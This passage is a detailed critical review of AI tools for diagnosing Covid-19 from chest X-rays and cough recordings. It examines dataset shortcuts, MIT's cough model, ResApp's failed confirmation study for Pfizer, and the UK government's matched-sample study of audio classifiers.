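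Another problem was what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which combined images from other collections under a new name. A researcher could train a model on one such dataset and test it on another without realizing that they contained the same images. In one paper, the supposedly external test set included both of the collections used for training. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" Covid-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

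The 22 papers on diagnosis from X-rays mostly reported high scores, with accuracies between 88% and 99% for the better-performing types of network. The reviewers judged the evidence for these models, and a model with a poor study behind it might still work in a hospital. They also excluded many papers, including some from leading journals, because essential details were missing. Some of the excluded models could have been good, but doctors could not have known which.

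### Tools that hospitals tested more carefully

Some developers did much more testing. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built for a group of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. The developers trained it mainly on 38,508 X-rays from the hospitals' own patients, restricted it to the lung area and rejected unusable images. They tested it on later patients and at two outside hospital systems before running it live.

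| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Public collections | Above 0.95 |
| The group's own patients, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 0.72 |
| Live use, January to March 2021 | 0.70 |

The researchers called their result on public data unrealistic. Its positive and negative images came from different collections, as in the study by DeGrave's team. The live result is the most informative, because it comes from 5,335 X-rays of patients whose infection status was unknown or negative at the time, 258 of whom turned out to be infected. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.73. The model did better on severe cases than on mild ones, which often scored as low as uninfected patients.

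Sun and colleagues also reported a precision of 97% and wrote that a high score was usually correct. Precision normally means positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, which should fall when fewer patients are infected. In this study it rose from 95% to 98% as prevalence fell from 7.1% to 3.5%, so the figure may describe negative results instead. About 95% of those would have been correct even if the model had classified every patient as uninfected.

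A test with an AUC of 0.70 can still be useful. The researchers compared it with the white blood cell count in suspected appendicitis, which has an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 and helps doctors when they combine it with an examination. They concluded that their software could assist with a diagnosis but was not adequate on its own. X-rays may contain too little information for a much better result. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* compared software directly with radiologists and reported an AUC of 0.68 for the software and 0.67 for the radiologists.

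Performance does not always fall this far at a new site. The triage model that found signs of Covid-19 in supposedly normal X-rays had an AUC of 0.925 on internal data and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies published between 2022 and 2025, none of which used chest X-rays. One model, which used chest CT scans to distinguish Covid-19, influenza and normal lungs, had an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. With chest X-rays, Zhang's team and Antony and colleagues were still finding evidence of shortcuts in 2023.

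Software also got better results when it had an easier task. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a tool at a national Covid-19 screening facility that looked for pneumonia of any kind. It had an AUC of 0.95 in live use. The reference standard was senior radiologists' readings, so missed infections that had left the lungs clear did not count as errors. Staff used the tool's results to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, and patients still needed a PCR test to diagnose Covid-19.

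## The MIT model that classified recorded coughs

A cough app needs only a phone, so it could reach people who live far from a laboratory or an X-ray machine. The best-known attempt came from the Auto-ID Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) reported that the laboratory's model could use a deliberate cough to detect 98.5% of officially diagnosed people and 100% of infected people who had no symptoms. The second result attracted the most attention because people who felt well caused a large share of the spread.

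### Collecting coughs online

In April 2020 the team opened a website where anyone could record a few coughs and answer ten multiple-choice questions. The questions covered age, sex, country, symptoms and any diagnosis, and whether it came from an official test, a doctor's assessment or the volunteer's own judgement. The site eventually collected more than 70,000 recordings, according to the MIT news release *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs*.

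The team took every volunteer who reported having Covid-19 in April or May, an estimated 2,660 people, and randomly chose the same number who did not. It trained the model on 4,256 of these people and tested it on the other 1,064. This was internal validation, because everyone had used the same website. The design was still better than drawing infected and uninfected people from separate collections, as many X-ray studies did.

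The team accepted only people who had been diagnosed less than a week earlier and had ongoing symptoms that began within the previous 20 days. Taken literally, this rule excludes anyone who never had symptoms, so it is unclear how the asymptomatic people counted in the 100% figure qualified.

### From a cough to a result

The software first cut each recording into six-second pieces and converted them into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To calculate these, a program divides the sound into very short slices, measures the energy in each frequency band, and condenses the measurements into a few numbers per slice. The bands are spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. The result is a grid of coefficients over time, which a network can process like an image.

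Next, the software multiplied each value in the grid by a random number from a Poisson distribution with a mean equal to the average of all the values. Laguarta and colleagues intended this "Poisson mask" to capture muscular degradation, and they report that removing it roughly doubled the error rate for officially tested people. That does not show that the mask measures muscle strength, because random noise can also help a network by making its training examples harder to memorize.

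The model then passed the grid to three copies of ResNet50, the image network that Ben Ahmed and colleagues used for X-rays. The MIT team had already trained each copy on another task, chosen to teach it about one supposed biomarker, or measurable sign of disease.

| Supposed biomarker | Task used for the earlier training | Accuracy on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal cords | Picking out the word "them" in audiobooks | 89% |
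| Mood | Recognizing eight emotional states in actors' speech | 71% |
| Lungs and airways | Telling English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs | 86% |

The final part of the model combined the three outputs into a single score. The reported results use only the first six seconds of each recording.

The team had developed these biomarkers to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Recognizes COVID-19 in the Sound of a Cough*, the team's earlier Covid-19 models, built from scratch, never exceeded about 70% accuracy. The researchers then tried the Alzheimer's model on the coughs, and it worked. Laguarta and colleagues saw this as evidence of a "striking similarity" between the two diseases. A simpler explanation is that the three networks had learned features of the voice that are useful for many tasks, including some unrelated to illness.

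MIT's news release describes the lung network as trained on coughs "to discern changes in lung and respiratory performance", but it was trained to identify the speaker's language. Laguarta and colleagues found that it contributed more than the other two networks.

### Two pairs of figures

The paper reports separate results for officially tested people and for people without symptoms. The last two columns are calculated from them.

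| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Positive results that are right at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with an official test | 98.5% | 94.2% | 17 | 15% |
| People without symptoms | 100% | 83.2% | 6 | 6% |

The model did worse overall on people without symptoms. It missed none of the infected ones, but its false positive rate was almost three times as high, at 16.8% instead of 5.8%. Subirana told IEEE Spectrum it was "a bit counterintuitive" that infections without symptoms were easier to detect, and suggested that other illnesses make Covid-19 harder to recognize in people who feel ill. If that were the reason, one would expect fewer false positives among people who feel well, not more.

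The second pair of figures matters more for the planned app because the model was meant to find infected people among those who felt well. Subirana stressed in the news release that it was not meant to tell whether a person's symptoms came from Covid-19 or from another condition such as flu or asthma.

The team marked its chosen cut-offs on the ROC curves of the held-back group, which suggests that it picked them after seeing the results. More seriously, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, found it unclear whether the team had properly kept the people without symptoms out of the training data. They thought the 100% figure might be due to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples.

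### Most of the infections were self-diagnosed

Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis using only Cough Recordings*, a review posted in January 2021, reports that only 13% of the positive labels (about 350 of 2,660 people) came from an official test. Another 28% (about 740) came from a doctor's assessment and 59% (about 1,570) from the volunteers' own. The review described the approach as promising but called for validation on verified cases in the general population.

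Laguarta and colleagues accepted that some labels were wrong, but argued that the larger and more varied sample made the model more robust. This is reasonable if the errors are random, because random errors largely cancel out. A network can learn to recognize cats even if a tenth of its training photos are randomly mislabeled. But errors in self-diagnosis follow a pattern. In April 2020, someone with a fever and a bad cough was likely to conclude that they had Covid-19, whether or not they did, while an infected person with a slight sniffle might report being healthy. A model trained on such labels may learn to recognize bad coughs rather than Covid-19. If half of the self-diagnosed volunteers had some other illness, about 30% of all the positive recordings came from uninfected people.

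The model was 18% better at classifying officially tested people than self-diagnosed ones. Laguarta and colleagues attributed the gap to volunteers misdiagnosing themselves, which is plausible. But tests that spring often went to seriously ill people, so the officially tested volunteers may also have had more distinctive coughs. In that case, the model's results for them would not carry over to people with mild infections or none of the usual symptoms.

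A later project had much less success with self-reported labels. *A Semi-Supervised Algorithm for Improving the Consistency of Crowdsourced Datasets* (2022) used COUGHVID, a public collection of coughs from volunteers. A model trained on the volunteers' own reports had an AUC of 0.562, barely better than guessing. After an algorithm made the labels more consistent, a new model reached a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 65.8%.

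The shortage of official tests also makes the MIT figures imprecise. About 532 of the 1,064 people whose recordings were held back to test the model were positive. If 13% of those 532 had an official test, the sensitivity of 98.5% is based on about 69 people, of whom the model missed one. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval from 92% to nearly 100%. The paper also reports an accuracy of 97.1% for officially tested people, which implies that about two thirds of them were positive. The other third would be roughly 35 uninfected people, which gives an interval for specificity of about 81% to 98%. If 20 of the 69 infected people had no symptoms, the interval for the 100% sensitivity reported for that group would start at 84%.

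### What volunteers could give away

Even if every label were correct, the recordings could contain clues that an app would never get from a new user. *COVID-19 detection from audio* (Coppock, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists the MIT study among those in which most participants already knew their infection status when they recorded themselves. People who have just learned that they are infected may sound anxious, cough harder or record in a different kind of room.

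The problem is worst for people without symptoms. Infected people who felt well could report a positive result only if they had already learned it from a test. The planned app was for people who did not know they were infected, so their voices would not reflect that knowledge. MIT's model was also unusually well equipped to detect anxiety, because the team had trained one of its three networks to recognize emotions, including fear and sadness. Laguarta and colleagues included that network because neurological decline can affect mood, but a frightened healthy person may sound much the same.

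Language could have been another shortcut. *Hi Sigma, do I have the Coronavirus?* (Subirana, Hueto and colleagues, 2020), the project's first report, had co-authors in Barcelona and Guadalajara as well as Massachusetts. If a larger share of the Spanish-speaking volunteers were infected, the network that could tell Spanish speakers from English speakers would have improved the score without detecting any disease. The website asked for each volunteer's country, but Pigoli and colleagues note that the paper lacks information on region and age that would help readers judge how well the results generalize. The team could have checked for this shortcut by reporting the results separately for each language.

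None of this proves the model used such clues. Infection may well change the sound of a cough, and Coppock and colleagues accept in their commentary that there is some evidence for this. But the study could not separate an effect of the virus from an effect of knowing about the infection.

### How 98.5% became the accuracy

The 98.5% figure is the model's sensitivity. The confusion with accuracy began in the paper's discussion section, which includes the claim that Covid-19 "can be discriminated with 98.5% accuracy", although the abstract gives all four figures correctly. MIT's news release gave the 98.5% and the 100% but neither specificity, so a journalist who relied on it would not have learned about the false positives.

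Quach's *Just cough into your phone, please* (The Register, 2020) reported "98.5 per cent accuracy" but warned that the study relied on the volunteers' honesty. Yalcinkaya's *This AI can detect the coughs of asymptomatic people with COVID-19* (2020) used the same figure for people without symptoms, though the model's accuracy in that group would be about 83% at 1% prevalence. BigDATAwire's headline, *AI Model Detects Asymptomatic COVID-19 from a Cough 100% of the Time* (2020), gave the model's sensitivity for people without symptoms. The BBC's *Algorithm spots 'Covid cough' inaudible to humans* reported a "98.5% success rate" without mentioning false positives, and quoted an AI commentator who did not see "a lot of downside". The Johns Hopkins review, which criticized the labels, also gave the overall accuracy as 98.5%.

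The news release also said about 2,500 recordings came from people "confirmed to have Covid-19", and the BBC repeated this. Based on the percentages in the review, official tests had confirmed only about 350 cases.

Some reporters explained the results better. Muoio's *MIT researchers' AI model detects COVID-19 by listening to coughs* gave accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as separate figures. DW's *When your smartphone knows you have COVID-19* (2020) explained that almost one in five uninfected people without symptoms would get a false warning, and that daily use could overwhelm laboratories.

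### A free test before the laboratory test

Laguarta and colleagues proposed a daily screening app to supplement PCR tests. Users would cough into their phones before going to school or work, and those with a positive result would get a laboratory test. The team argued that such an app would cost almost nothing to run and would find people whom temperature checks miss, citing a study in which only 45% of patients with mild or moderate Covid-19 had a fever.

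Suppose that 10,000 people without symptoms use the app and 1% of them are infected. At the reported rates, it would detect all 100 infected people and give about 1,663 of the 9,900 uninfected people a false positive, so fewer than 6% of the positive results would be right. If those rates held in practice, the laboratory would still need to test only about 1,763 people instead of 10,000, and it would find nearly six times as many infections per test as it would by testing people at random. More of the positive results would be right in a worse outbreak. Lehrer-Small (2021), in *How an AI app that detects COVID carriers by their cough*, reports that 5% of adults and nearly 10% of young people without reported symptoms or exposure tested positive in the Los Angeles school district's testing program. At those infection rates, 24% and about 40% of positive results would be right.

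Daily use, which the team wanted, would produce many false positives. According to the paper, US laboratories could process at most 823,000 tests a day in mid-July 2020. If 1% of users were infected, about 4.7 million daily users, or 1.4% of the population, would produce enough positive results to use up all of those tests, leaving none for patients who were ill. If errors were independent from one day to the next, 60% of uninfected students would get at least one false positive in a five-day school week. If the errors came from a lasting trait, such as a student's voice, about a sixth of uninfected students would test positive nearly every day and would soon learn to ignore the app.

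Laguarta and colleagues proposed dealing with false positives by testing groups. In their example, a class of 25 students counts as positive only if at least three of them test positive. They calculated that this would produce a false alarm in just 1% of uninfected classes, so on a campus with 2,500 uninfected students, only 25 would need a laboratory test. But if errors are independent, false alarms are that rare only when each student's false positive rate is about 1.8%. At 5.8%, the rate for officially tested people, 17% of uninfected classes would trigger an alarm. At 16.8%, the rate for people without symptoms, 82% would, and about 2,000 of the 2,500 uninfected students would need a laboratory test. Keeping false alarms below 1% at that rate would require a threshold of ten positive results per class. On average, a class would reach ten only when about seven of its students were infected.

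These calculations assume the 100% sensitivity figure is correct. If the true figure were 60%, the app would clear 40 of the 100 infected people to go to class or work. Lehrer-Small quotes a high school teacher in Providence, Rhode Island, who worried that a pre-screening app could give school leaders a false sense of security.

### What happened to the app

The team planned to release a free app with a company if the FDA approved it. HealthLeaders reported that the team was expected to seek FDA approval for the app, which was derived from Alzheimer's research. The paper mentions clinical trials under way in several hospitals and an agreement with a Fortune 100 company to demonstrate the model. It also lists hospital partners in the United States, Spain, Mexico and Italy. The team was still working on the app in January 2021, according to Lehrer-Small. There appears to be no public record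 of an FDA submission, a release or any results from the hospital trials.

No one appears to have repeated the result on new data, either. Other researchers would have needed the model or the recordings, and Coppock and colleagues do not list the MIT team among the four that had released any code or data by mid-2021. *Virufy* (2020), a paper from a rival cough project, had already said that closed datasets made such models hard to judge.

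Studies of similar models are the nearest substitute, and their results vary widely. *COVID-19 Cough Classification using Machine Learning and Global Smartphone Recordings* (2020) trained a ResNet50 on Coswara, another collection of volunteers' recordings, and reported an AUC of 0.98 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the same data for testing. This shows that a similar network and dataset can produce figures like MIT's, but the same kinds of clue could have raised the results of both studies. *IATos* (2021), a project in Buenos Aires, reported an accuracy of 86% for forced coughs. It used PCR results as labels, so it did not rely on self-diagnosis, but most of its participants knew their status too.

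Models of this kind have done much worse on recordings from a different source than their training data. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection* (2025) tested newer audio networks on both public collections, Coswara and COUGHVID. One network trained on Coswara detected 102 of 136 infected people when tested on that collection, but only 10 of 216 when tested on COUGHVID. Even the networks trained on COUGHVID had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.63 there.

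A model trained on coughs from spring 2020 might also have become outdated. *Limitations of the Cough Sound-Based COVID-19 Diagnosis Artificial Intelligence Model* tested a different cough model on recordings from later waves of the pandemic. Its AUC was 0.93 on early recordings, but on the Coswara dataset it fell from 0.83 for the Alpha variant to 0.77 for Delta and 0.55 for Omicron. The strongest evidence on whether such models can work comes from a large British study with PCR-confirmed labels, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), which found no advantage over asking people about their symptoms.

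## ResApp's cough test and Pfizer's confirmation study

The Australian company ResApp Health tried its Covid-19 cough test on new people and announced the result, which no one appears to have done with MIT's cough model. ResApp had about 20 employees and was listed on a stock exchange. Rose reports in *Pfizer’s $125m offer for ResApp nears vote* that doctors already used another of its apps, ResAppDx, to help diagnose pneumonia and asthma in remote consultations. The patient coughs five times into the phone and an algorithm analyzes the sound.

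### The pilot

ResApp Health first published its Covid-19 results on 22 March 2022 in *ResApp announces positive results for a new novel smartphone-based COVID-19 screening test*. The pilot had 741 participants in the United States and India, 446 of whom tested positive by PCR. ResApp reported an AUC of 0.93. At one possible cut-off, the software had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%.

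These figures came from cross-validation, a form of internal validation, so the people held back for each test were from the same study as those used for training. ResApp also chose its example cut-off after seeing the results.

The AUC was for coughs and reported symptoms combined. ResApp gave no figure for coughs alone, so it is unclear how much the sound contributed. Its American press release, *Detecting COVID-19 using only a smartphone* (2022), did not mention the symptoms.

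ResApp wrote that its test's sensitivity exceeded the "real-world measured sensitivity of rapid antigen tests". The comparison was unfair because the antigen figures came from reviews of tests already in use, while ResApp's came from the data it had used to develop its software. It also ignored specificity. The FDA recommended a specificity of at least 98% for home antigen tests, and a test with 80% specificity gives ten times as many false positives among uninfected people as one with 98%.

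ResApp wanted to sell the test for screening employees, students, travellers and sports crowds. A negative result would spare them an antigen or PCR test. Most people in such groups feel well, but only 14 of the pilot's participants had no symptoms, and the company acknowledged that the software did worse on them.

### Pfizer's condition

On 11 April, Pfizer offered 11.5 Australian cents a share for ResApp, or about A$100 million in total. The shares had last closed at 9 cents. Biotech Daily (2022) reported that Pfizer had also agreed to a research licence worth A$3 million up front.

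ResApp then hired the firm BDO to judge whether the price was fair. BDO's draft report valued the shares at 14.6 to 27.7 cents, with a preferred value of 20.7 cents, so Pfizer's offer was too low. In June the two companies agreed that the price would depend on a new study. Pfizer would pay 20.7 cents a share if the software reached a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 71%, and 14.6 cents if it did not. The software could pass with a sensitivity six percentage points lower than in the pilot and a specificity nine points lower. Biotech Daily's *Resapp Health* (2022) reported that the shares rose 50% that day, to 16.5 cents.

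The contract in ResApp Health's *Increased Scheme Consideration from Pfizer* (2022) describes the study's design. ResApp would analyze recordings from about 150 infected and 150 uninfected people in the United States, and from about 100 infected and 1,000 uninfected people in India, with PCR as the reference standard. The company could not retrain the software on the new recordings. It also had to give the locked algorithm and the audio files to a statistician both sides had approved, and the statistician's own run had to meet the same minimums. ResApp also had to guarantee that it knew of nothing likely to make the software fail.

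This was a much better test than the pilot because the parties had fixed the software, the reference standard and the pass mark in advance. But it was not a full external validation, because the new participants came from ResApp's own recruitment sites in the two countries. Passing would probably have been harder at unfamiliar hospitals.

### The result

The software failed on both measures, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 58%. ResApp's shares fell by 28.6% to 12.5 cents on 21 June, according to Biotech Daily's *Resapp Fails Confirmation Target* (2022). Tony Keating, the chief executive, said he was still confident that the algorithms could detect Covid-19 from coughs, but that they needed "further refinement, testing and validation". He added that ResApp now had more than 1,300 new recordings with PCR results for training. In its annual report, *Appendix 4E* (2022), ResApp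 Health called the performance "not commercially viable".

The annual report lists 1,566 new participants and the contract about 1,400, so the number of people behind each percentage is uncertain. If the contract's numbers are about right, Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 88% for the sensitivity, so the software could have missed the 86% minimum by chance. Chance cannot explain the specificity, which was 13 percentage points too low and has an interval of 55% to 61%.

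The table shows what the difference would mean for 1,000 people, 5% of whom are infected.

| | Pilot figures | Confirmation figures |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people detected | 46 | 42 |
| Infected people missed | 4 | 8 |
| False positives | 190 | 399 |
| People who need a follow-up test | 236 | 441 |
| Positive results that are right | 19% | 10% |
| Negative results that are right | 99.5% | 98.6% |

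Twice as many infected people would go undetected, and false positives would also roughly double. An employer that would otherwise give everyone an antigen or PCR test could still avoid more than half of those tests, but would miss about one infection in six.

### Why the software did worse on new people

ResApp said it was investigating new variants, changes in the other diseases among people being tested, confounders, and biases in the training data. Another possible cause is a cut-off that suited only the pilot's participants. The published figures rule out some of these as the main explanation.

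A badly placed cut-off would have raised either sensitivity or specificity while lowering the other. Both fell, so the software must have become worse at telling infected people from uninfected ones. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the scores of infected and uninfected people form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

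d = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and the AUC is the area to the left of d / √2. For the pilot, d is about 2.2 and the AUC is 0.94, close to the 0.93 that ResApp reported. For the confirmation study, d is about 1.2 and the AUC is 0.80. On the same assumption, raising specificity to Pfizer's minimum of 71% would have reduced sensitivity to about 74%, so no cut-off would have met both conditions.

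New variants cannot explain most of the decline either. A variant may change how infected people cough, which would affect sensitivity, but it has no direct effect on uninfected people. Specificity, which is measured in uninfected people, fell by 22 percentage points. The pilot also ran while Delta and then Omicron was dominant, and ResApp reported consistent performance in both periods, although it gave no figures. Variants may still have contributed to the smaller fall in sensitivity.

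The large fall in specificity suggests a problem with how the software scored uninfected people, particularly in India. Based on the contract's numbers, about 1,000 of the 1,150 uninfected participants were Indian. The software's specificity in India would then have been at most 67% if it had wrongly flagged every uninfected American, and lower if it had correctly cleared any of them. ResApp had reported consistent results across locations in the pilot, so either the Indian participants differed from those in the pilot or the pilot had overestimated how well the software worked in India.

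More of the uninfected people in the second study may have had colds or flu. In March, ResApp had tried to rule out false positives from other illnesses by running the software on pre-pandemic recordings of 1,007 patients with asthma, pneumonia and other respiratory conditions. Specificity was above 90%, which the company took as proof that the software was detecting Covid-19 and not respiratory illness in general. Oddly, though, these sick patients produced fewer false positives than the pilot's own uninfected participants at the cut-off ResApp had proposed. Their recordings came from an earlier project, so differences in how the two projects recorded coughs or asked about symptoms may have lowered the scores. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how the software would classify someone with a cold in 2022.

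The pilot may also have been misleading. ResApp recruited people at home, at testing clinics and in hospitals, and 60% of them were infected, compared with about 18% in the plan for the second study. If infected participants were more likely to be in hospital, the software could have learned to recognize hospital recordings. Cross-validation would not have revealed such recruitment bias, a known problem in cough data, because the held-back participants would show the same pattern.

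The published figures don't show whether the uninfected participants differed from those in the pilot or the pilot was flawed from the start. ResApp could have narrowed this down by publishing separate results for each country, place of recording and set of symptoms. It could also have shown whether the coughs improved accuracy beyond symptoms alone. In the confirmation study, sensitivity and specificity add up to 142%. The Covid Symptom Study's formula, which used only four symptoms, age and sex, reached 143% in its British test group and 149% among American users. The comparison is rough because the participants and periods differed, but it gives no sign that recording a cough was better than asking a few questions.

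### Why Pfizer raised its offer anyway

After the failed study, Pfizer's offer stood at 14.6 cents a share. On 3 August Pfizer raised it to 20.8 cents, slightly more than it had promised to pay if the software passed. The new price reflected the independent expert's preferred value, according to BiotechDispatch's *Pfizer raises offer for Australian digital health company*. Albany Advertiser's *Pfizer Australia again revises share offer on back of ResApp COVID cough* reported that the expert, BDO, had hardly changed its valuation since the failure, with a range of 14.6 to 27.9 cents. BDO was valuing the whole company, which also had ResAppDx and a sleep apnoea app that the FDA had cleared in July.

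Pfizer also needed the shareholders' approval. The takeover required 75% of the votes cast and a majority of the shareholders who voted, however few shares each held, so a large group of small investors could block it. The Sentiment's *ResApp Board and Shareholders at odds over Pfizer takeover* describes hundreds of strangers who had met anonymously on social media and campaigned against the bid. The analyst Arun George concluded in George and Yan's *Daily Briefs Healthcare* that these "defiant retail shareholders" had forced Pfizer to pay more.

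Some shareholders remained unhappy with the price. In September, 82% of the votes but only 62% of the voting shareholders were in favour, according to Biotech Daily (2022). Pfizer completed the purchase on 26 September (ResApp Health, *Scheme of Arrangement has been Implemented*, 2022). Four weeks before the sale, ResApp wrote in its annual report that it still needed more patients to train and validate the algorithms, so the higher price is not evidence that the Covid-19 test had improved.

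### News reports after the failed study

The financial press reported the failure at once, though not always clearly. Stockhead gave the new figures but wrote that the app "might need a bit of fine tuning", and repeated the hope that the technology could eventually phase out PCR tests. Biotech Daily put the failure in its headline but misreported the pilot's 80% specificity as a second sensitivity figure. Rose's July article said a confirmation study had found "more work was needed", but gave neither percentage.

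Some later coverage omitted the confirmation study. New Atlas' *Pfizer pays almost $120 million for app that detects COVID* reported the completed deal using only the pilot's 92% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and attributed the result "solely" to the sound of a cough. It also quoted a Pfizer spokesperson who called the preliminary data encouraging and said the company looked forward to refining the algorithm and working with regulators. Two readers commented that a 20% false positive rate was far too high, though the rate in the confirmation study had been 42%.

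## The UK government's study of cough and voice classifiers

The largest study of Covid-19 audio models was part of the British government's response to the pandemic. Its organizers collected recordings from 67,842 people with a PCR result, 23,514 of them positive. Coppock and colleagues analyzed the recordings to find out whether a model could detect infection more accurately from a voice or a cough than from self-reported symptoms. Earlier work had made this look likely. By July 2022 they had found 93 published papers with evidence in favour of audio tests, of which 75 reported an AUC (or an F1 score) above 0.75 and 44 reported a score above 0.90.

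### Four recordings and three models

People joined the study between March 2021 and March 2022 through NHS Test and Trace or REACT (Real-time Assessment of Community Transmission), a survey of how common the infection was. Test and Trace gave PCR tests to people in England who had developed symptoms, and invited them to take part. REACT tested a random sample of people on the NHS patient register. All the PCR results came from official records, so unlike MIT's study, this one did not depend on self-diagnosis.

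Participants used a website to record themselves reading the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathing out sharply three times, coughing once, and then coughing three times in a row. They also reported their symptoms. The team removed 5,157 records for reasons such as a missing recording, a PCR laboratory under investigation for unreliable results, or a recording sent more than ten days after the test result.

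The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, including which participants would go into each training and test set, so they could not try many divisions of the data and report the most striking one. They trained three kinds of model so that a poor result would be harder to blame on one weak method. The simplest, a support vector machine, used 6,373 standard measurements of each sound. The second was a version of ResNet50, the network in MIT's model, that also estimates how uncertain each result is. The third was a transformer, a more recent type of network, which had already learned general features of sound from about two million clips. The transformer usually did best, and its best results came from the spoken sentence. The figures below are for the transformer on that sentence unless stated otherwise.

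When the team divided participants at random, as most earlier studies had done, the AUC was 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838 to 0.854).

### How recruitment inflated the score

Coppock and colleagues suspected that this apparent success came mainly from how people had entered the study. In 2021, someone in England with a new cough could get a PCR test through Test and Trace and then receive an invitation to take part. Infected people who felt well usually had no reason to take a test, so they rarely received one. REACT, which tested people whether or not they felt ill, supplied a higher proportion of uninfected participants. As a result, nearly all the infected participants had symptoms and most of the uninfected ones did not.

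Covid-19 does cause symptoms, but this recruitment bias made the link much stronger among participants than in the general population. The table compares the participants with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected. The last row is for a rule that classifies people as infected if they have any symptom and healthy otherwise.

| | Study participants | General population |
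|---|---|---|
| Infected people with symptoms | 96% | 65% |
| Uninfected people with symptoms | 27% | 20% |
| AUC of the "any symptom" rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Among the participants, a single question about symptoms would have been as accurate as the audio model. A model could reach the same score by detecting a blocked nose, a hoarse voice or a bad cough, without detecting anything specific to Covid-19. One of the researchers, quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Study shows lack of reliability*, said the model had learned to treat symptoms in the audio as a "proxy for Covid-19 infection" and so diagnosed too many cases.

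Recruitment can also create links between voice and infection that do not exist outside the study. If retired people were especially willing to join through REACT, which supplied more uninfected people, an older-sounding voice would become a sign that someone was uninfected, even if age had no effect on the risk of infection. A model could use this clue to classify held-back participants, who were recruited in the same way, but the clue would not help it classify people who were not.

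The team's other tests did not reveal the problem. One test set included regions, ethnic groups and first languages that the researchers had kept out of the training data, and the AUC was still 0.800. Another contained only people who joined after 29 November 2021, and the AUC was 0.818. Both sets had the same recruitment bias as the training data, just as X-ray images from different hospitals can contain the same shortcuts.

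### Matching people with the same symptoms

To remove the bias, the researchers used matching. They sorted people into groups with the same recruitment route, gender and ten-year age band, and the same answers on cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. Within each group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, chosen at random. If a group contained 40 infected and 25 uninfected people, they would keep 25 of each. The final test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people.

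In this set, 93% of infected people and 93% of uninfected people had symptoms, so the "any symptom" rule has an AUC of 0.50. To do better, a model has to distinguish infected from uninfected people with the same reported symptoms. The audio model's AUC fell to 0.619 (0.594 to 0.644), and the fall was similar for all four kinds of recording.

| Recording | AUC, random division | AUC, matched test set |
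|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.561 |
| Sharp breaths out | 0.750 | 0.581 |

The models in the last column had fewer training examples, but this explains little of the fall, because the same sentence model scored 0.800 on unmatched people. The team also tried training on matched data, in case the model had learned to detect symptoms instead of a subtler sign of infection. The AUC rose only to 0.635, and it was 0.604 on matched participants who joined later. The matched training set had just 5,198 people, so the model could still have missed a subtle sign.

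Matching gives the audio model no credit for detecting a cough, even though coughing is a real effect of Covid-19. But an app can ask users whether they have a cough, which is easier and more reliable than inferring it from a recording. The matched AUC measures what a recording reveals beyond the answers to such questions. It also reflects the harder task of telling Covid-19 from a cold or flu. The researchers separately tested how well the model would do in a population where many people have no symptoms, which the matched AUC does not measure.

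### Audio, symptoms, or both

Coppock and colleagues selected participants from their test data to imitate a general population. In this sample, 65% of infected people had symptoms, and the two groups had the same mix of ages and genders. The share of uninfected people with symptoms was 10%, 20% or 30% in different versions. The team compared the audio model with a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained on symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking. A third model used the same information plus the audio model's score. With symptoms in 20% of uninfected people, the results were:

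| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 | 0.717 to 0.748 |
| Symptoms and personal details | 0.757 | 0.743 to 0.771 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.772 to 0.801 |

The paper's title says that audio classifiers "show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers". This is accurate for an app that replaces the symptom questions with a recording, which would do slightly worse than the questions alone. It is too strong for an app that uses both, because adding audio raised the AUC by 0.03, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹).

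Even this small gain might not hold up in a real app. Some of it may come from confounders that the team did not measure. The questionnaire was also easy to improve on, because it covered cough, sore throat, shortness of breath and a runny or blocked nose, but not fever or loss of smell. In the Covid Symptom Study, loss of smell or taste alone was about as accurate as the full formula, so a recording might add less to a questionnaire that included that symptom.

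### Design choices that raise or lower a score

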